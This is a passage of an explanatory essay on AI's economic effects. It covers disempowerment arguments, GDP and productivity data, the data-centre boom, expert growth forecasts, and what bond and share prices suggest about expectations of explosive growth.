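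The evidence indicates that hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI has slowed, with AI as one likely cause among several. This slowdown is weak evidence about the next few years, because Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios hardly differ before 2027.

### If employers no longer need people

Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, but most economists expect far smaller losses. The largest social change would come if machines did nearly all the work, as in models of full automation. Some writers think most people would then lose political power as well as wages.

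Some writers argue that people have power because others need their work. Employers need workers, who can therefore bargain or strike. Governments need people to pay taxes and to staff offices and armies, which gives rulers a reason to keep the population educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI and robots did this work better and more cheaply, income would go to the owners of the machines, and governments would depend on those owners. Everyone else might keep the right to vote, but those in power would have little reason to respect it. Jan Kulveit and co-authors called this process "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called it the "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil-rich states whose rulers can neglect citizens because they don't need their taxes.

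The premise that employers will stop needing people is the least certain. After earlier waves of automation, people moved into new kinds of work. Korinek told Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* that intelligent machines would learn the new jobs too, leaving displaced workers with "nothing to switch to". That follows if machines can learn every job and do it as cheaply as people. Until then, AI could give some workers more bargaining power. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, electricians and builders earn a third more because their work is the bottleneck, and a strike by them would do more damage than it would today. Power would shift from office workers to manual workers before workers as a whole lost it, if they ever did.

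Demand for human company might also keep people in work, as Coyle expects. But jobs that survive for this reason don't necessarily give workers much power. Domestic service was the largest occupation for British women before the First World War, and most servants had little say over their hours or living conditions. If a small number of owners received most of the income, many of the remaining jobs might involve looking after those owners.

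Being needed has not always given workers power. After the Black Death, English landlords tried and failed to hold wages down, but in much of eastern Europe, landlords who were short of workers eventually bound the peasants to the land. Today's pensioners have political power even though employers don't need them, because politicians fear them. But pensioners have savings and legal claims from decades of work as well as votes, while a generation that never had jobs would have only votes.

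The oil comparison is disputed too. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil didn't make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. So workers' loss of economic importance may be most dangerous where institutions are already weak.

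### Ownership and taxes

Wider ownership would weaken the argument, because people who own part of the machinery don't depend entirely on wages. The richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares held by households. Governments could spread ownership through public funds. Norway invests its oil money in one, and Alaska's has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* raises similar possibilities for a future with unprecedented unemployment, including basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity, but says the company is less certain of the right answers in that case.

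Korinek and colleagues calculate that in their extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore knowledge workers' income to what it would have been without AI. That is about as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, its main programmes for the old. No country has made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology. The transfer would take about a sixth of capital income, or a quarter of what remains after replacing worn-out equipment. After paying for it, owners of capital would still be far better off than without AI.

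The gains from a smaller boom could be harder to share. In one scenario, AI is used as widely as in the substantial scenario but takes over more tasks and creates no new ones, displaced workers struggle to find jobs, and companies find it hard to add machinery. GDP would be only 7.2% higher, and compensating knowledge workers would use up 84% of the gain. Society could then face a bitter fight over income even with growth that is unremarkable compared with what explosive-growth models predict.

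Even a large boom wouldn't help a country whose workers lost their jobs to AI owned abroad. If AI replaced the two million people in Philippine outsourcing, much of the profit would go to foreign AI companies and their customers. The Philippine government couldn't easily tax those companies or customers, so it might have to rely on other countries to share the gains.

### Votes and soldiers

Voters in a democracy can tax the owners of machines even if nobody needs the voters' labour. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument would reply that elections depend on people to carry out the results. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. A government whose soldiers, police and officials were obedient machines would not face the risk that they might refuse orders.

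Laws could keep people in those jobs even after machines could do them, and would slow economic growth slightly because only a small part of the workforce does such work. Voters would have the best chance of passing these laws while employers and governments still needed their cooperation. Voters would have many elections in which to act if AI replaced workers over forty years, but perhaps only one or two if it took five.

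## What measured growth, forecasters and markets show

If AI transforms the economy within a few years, the change should eventually appear in national statistics. So far American growth has been good but not unusual. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so output rose by about 1.1% from the second quarter to the third.

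BEA first estimated growth for the quarter at 3.4%. Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because government statisticians had revised its price, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The estimate of growth before adjusting for inflation rose by only 0.6 points, so about a third of the 0.9-point revision came from lower price estimates rather than extra spending. AI makes such prices harder to measure, because when a software company adds AI features and charges more, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase is inflation and how much pays for a better product.

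Quarterly growth also varies widely. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) reports that in late November, estimates from partial data for the last quarter of 2026 were around 2.9%.

Labour productivity is closer to what AI should affect. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, while hours worked rose by 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That figure came out before BEA revised GDP upwards, so it is probably too low. Growth over the year to the third quarter was lower, at 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2% a year,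 compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

Even the 2.2% figure is uncertain. In March BLS (2026) raised it from 2.0%, partly because it had lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters. That 0.2-point revision is nearly three times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to annual productivity growth.

### How much of the upturn is AI

Syverson (2026), who helped develop the productivity J-curve, dates the start of the faster growth to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Companies were investing little in AI at the time, and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. He therefore doubts that AI alone started the upturn, though he thinks it may be contributing by now. If AI explained the whole increase from 1.5% to 2.2%, it would be adding 0.7 percentage points a year, close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate.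 The timing suggests that its contribution is smaller, unless whatever began the upturn has since faded.

A second way to look for AI's effect on productivity is to compare industries. Syverson set each sector's use of AI against the change in its contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. Sectors that used more AI improved more, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens the link because its productivity grew much faster even though few retailers use AI. Without retail the link is more than twice as strong, but Syverson acknowledges that excluding a sector because it doesn't fit is risky.

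Federal Reserve economists have reached similar conclusions. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have grown faster, but this explains little of the national increase. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts industries by their exposure to AI and finds that productivity in each group has mostly kept to its earlier trend. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call AI's effect on national productivity small so far, but expect it to become large and long-lasting.

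Company executives report gains from AI at their own firms, but *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The gains also seemed to come more from new products and extra demand than from cutting costs.

### Building data centres

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it productively, because building data centres adds to GDP. Spending on them and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of American GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the boom to estimate how much it has raised output.

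Furman estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, the AI investment boom had raised American GDP by about 0.3% in total since mid-2024, or a little over a tenth of a percentage point a year. The effect is surprisingly small because most of the equipment, such as chips and servers, comes from abroad. GDP counts what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, so $100 million spent on a data centre would add only $25 million to GDP.

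Rising share prices during the boom made people richer, and they spent some of the gains. Including that spending, GDP is about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 points lower. If both the building and the share gains disappeared, growth in Furman's model would fall by about half a point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. He warns that this is one model and "not the definitive truth".

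The research firm Capital Economics gets a somewhat larger figure, about 0.3 percentage points of growth in 2025 and roughly the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*. The national accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, so researchers have to decide how much software to include and how many of the imported computers to count.

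The boom has also displaced some other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. After adjusting for costs, factory construction was down 22% in a year and office construction 13%. Furman's model can explain at least part of this. When extra demand arrives in an economy with little slack, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, and companies and households put off other projects.

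### Why a few quarters can't decide it

These figures fit the view that AI is a platform shift, and they fit the early years of a general-purpose technology. They also fit the view that AI matters less than the smartphone, since productivity growth sped up before most people had tried a chatbot. They are not evidence against the bolder positions, because few people who expect a new industrial revolution expected it to show up in 2026 GDP.

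If quarterly growth typically differs from its trend by about two percentage points, roughly as it has since the start of 2025, the average of four quarters has a margin of error of about two points in either direction. It would take about four years of quarterly data to be confident that the trend had risen from 2% to 3%, but a jump to 15% would be clear in the first quarter.

### What the forecasters expected

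The best survey of expert opinion is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, the survey covered 69 leading economists, 52 people working on AI in companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

The survey asked separately how capable AI will become and how that will affect the economy. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and gave the probability that each would be closest to what happens. They forecast the American economy first without assuming any scenario, then under each one. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably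 as a person. Karger and colleagues also reminded respondents that rules, habits or technical difficulties could delay the use of AI.

The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%, higher than the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, but well within the range of past US growth. Economists on average gave a 47% chance to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress.

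If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% in 2050. Economists were 80% confident that it would be between 1.0% and 7.0%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, a share they last reached in 1939. These forecasts for work and wealth are closer to a discontinuity than the forecast for growth.

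The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.3% without rapid progress and 3.5% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%. Now suppose both give it a 14% chance, but one expects growth of 1% with rapid progress and the other 7%. Their forecasts are 2.1% and 3.0%, more than twice as far apart. Differences within each group of experts were also larger than differences between groups, so the disagreement isn't simply between economists and AI companies.

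This result conflicts with the claim by O'Neill and colleagues that economists and AI researchers forecast different growth mainly because they disagree about AGI. Both can be partly right. The published forecasts O'Neill and colleagues reviewed often assume today's AI, while Karger and colleagues asked everyone to imagine the same advanced machines. An economist who isn't asked to imagine such machines may seem to doubt the technology when they actually doubt its economic effects.

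### Is 3.5% too low?

Growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050. Under the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI would produce that gain by making only a fifth of the economy free, so the gain is modest for machines that outperform people at most tasks.

The economists gave several reasons for their caution. Some parts of the economy would still depend on people. Earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, power stations and chip factories take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars could cancel some of the gains. Some pointed out that no rich country has sustained double-digit growth. The survey's condition about cost also helps explain the low number, because a machine that costs as much as a worker saves an employer nothing.

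These reasons are much stronger for 2030 than for 2050. If the machines exist in 2030, that leaves twenty years for companies to adopt them and for engineers to make them cheaper. Factories took about forty years to electrify, but workers have taken up AI at least as fast as they took up the PC, and AI can help with its own installation. The lack of precedent for double-digit growth is also a weaker objection here, since the scenario itself has no precedent. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs, which also produce the largest gains in growth models.

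The economists may have thought about obstacles that the models leave out. They may also have answered a strange question by staying close to familiar numbers, as people often do. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Its sample of 69 economists is also small, although Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to allow for people who didn't reply.

### The July letter and the November forecasts

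The economists' open letter, *We Must Act Now*, appeared four and a half months after the survey closed. The letter, which is a few sentences long, raises the possibility of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. It mentions "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, AP reported. It calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer AI to complement people.

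The signatories disagree on many other issues. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman on the left, Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right, and the technology executives Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt. The former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke also signed, according to The Decoder.

Acemoglu also signed, despite having published one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on growth. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, he commented on redirecting AI so that it benefits workers, not on fast growth. Furman signed as well, though in November he described the evidence that AI was already raising productivity as "debatable and not large". Signing was consistent with their views because somebody who gives rapid progress a 14% chance has good reason to want preparations, just as people insure houses that probably won't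 burn down.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", moved its forecast dates for advanced AI sharply earlier. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

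Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, said he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason, so his forecast is open to Kapoor and colleagues' objection that mathematics is unusually easy to check.

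Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 review of arguments about explosive growth, remains more cautious about dates. In a debate on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040. So someone can find explosive growth plausible and still expect a fairly ordinary economy for another decade.

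The November forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do, but the survey found that experts disagreed mainly about its economic effects. If the economists accepted the bolder dates and raised their chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, but kept their view of its effects, their growth forecast for 2050 would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.9%. This calculation treats the median answers as one person's. AI researchers who want to change economists' growth forecasts would do better to argue about robots, building costs and adoption than about dates.

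### What interest rates should reveal

Market prices might be a better guide than forecasts, because investors lose money when they are wrong and forecasters lose little. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to gauge whether investors expect explosive growth. (Halperin later co-wrote the forecasting survey.) People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Companies would also compete for money to build very profitable machines. Both effects should push real rates up as soon as investors expect explosive growth, well before it begins.

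In the simplest version of the theory:

real interest rate = people's impatience + expected growth in consumption per person

If people want 1% a year for waiting to spend their money, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear of AI would also raise rates, because somebody who thinks AI will kill everyone in fifteen years has no reason to save for a pension.

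Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries using surveys of forecasters and the prices of inflation-linked bonds, whose payments adjust for inflation. Long-term interest rates after inflation tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. At the start of 2023, the American government could borrow for thirty years at about 1.5% above inflation. The researchers concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within those thirty years.

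The theory is less sensitive than it first appears, though, because investors care most about having money in futures where they are poor. The table applies the same formula to a thirty-year bond, assuming ordinary growth of 2% for twenty years, then some chance that growth jumps to 30% for the last ten.

| Chance of explosive growth | Real interest rate on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
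| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 12.3% |

A one-in-ten chance of an economic revolution would raise the rate by only a third of a point, too little to distinguish from the bond market's usual movements. By late 2025 the actual thirty-year rate was about 2.5%, a point higher than in early 2023. That increase is roughly what a one-in-four chance would produce in the example, but larger government deficits and Federal Reserve policy explain it at least as well. The same kind of bond paid more than 4% in early 2000. So the test is fairly good evidence that investors as a whole do not think explosive growth is more likely than not, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they put the chance at 2% or 15%.

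In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to separate AI's effect on interest rates from other influences by measuring how American bond yields moved around the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024. Those other influences change little within a few days, so a sudden movement is easier to connect to AI. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors had lowered their expectations of growth or come to think extreme outcomes less likely.

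A fall in interest rates is the opposite of what the hopeful version of the theory predicts, but it doesn't prove that investors thought AI unimportant. They may have expected more from a particular release. Workers who read about a capable new model may also worry about their jobs and save more, which would push rates down even if the economy were about to grow quickly. There were also few releases to study, and all of them came before AI agents could do long tasks.

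That last possibility is a weakness in the test, because the formula treats the country as a single household that shares in the growth. In a future like Anthropic's extreme scenario, knowledge workers would want to save more and owners of capital less, and the effect on interest rates would depend on which group changed its saving more.

A boom in AI investment can also raise real rates even if no one expects explosive growth, because companies borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres compete with other borrowers. A rise in rates over the next few years would therefore not be enough to show that markets expect explosive growth.

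### Share prices

Share prices have reacted much more strongly than bonds. By Furman's count, seven companies involved in building AI account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Soto and colleagues write that financial markets respond quickly to news about AI, while figures for output and jobs show little sign of a broad transformation.

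High share prices are ambiguous evidence about growth. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. In the simple theory behind the table, the two effects cancel exactly for the market as a whole. Differences between companies' share prices mostly reflect which companies investors expect to profit, and suppliers of the new platform would get rich in a platform shift as well as in a discontinuity.

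Investors seem to distinguish between companies. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang found that after ChatGPT's release, stock returns were higher for firms whose workers did more of the tasks generative AI could help with, by about 0.4% a day at first. Investors apparently expected those firms to gain from doing that work more cheaply. But in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention with a capable model it had trained cheaply, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in a day. Cheaper AI should be good for growth, since more firms can afford to use it, but Nvidia's shareholders were worried about how many chips those firms would buy.

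Investors may also be wrong. Few foresaw in 2022 how much companies would spend on AI; if more had, the seven companies' shares would already have been expensive. Anyone who thinks markets are underestimating explosive growth can borrow at today's long-term rates and profit when other investors come to agree. But a fund manager who makes that bet may first have to explain years of losses to clients. And if growth takes off when the believers expect but other investors change their minds only at the last moment, the believers will profit just as everyone is about to become much richer anyway.
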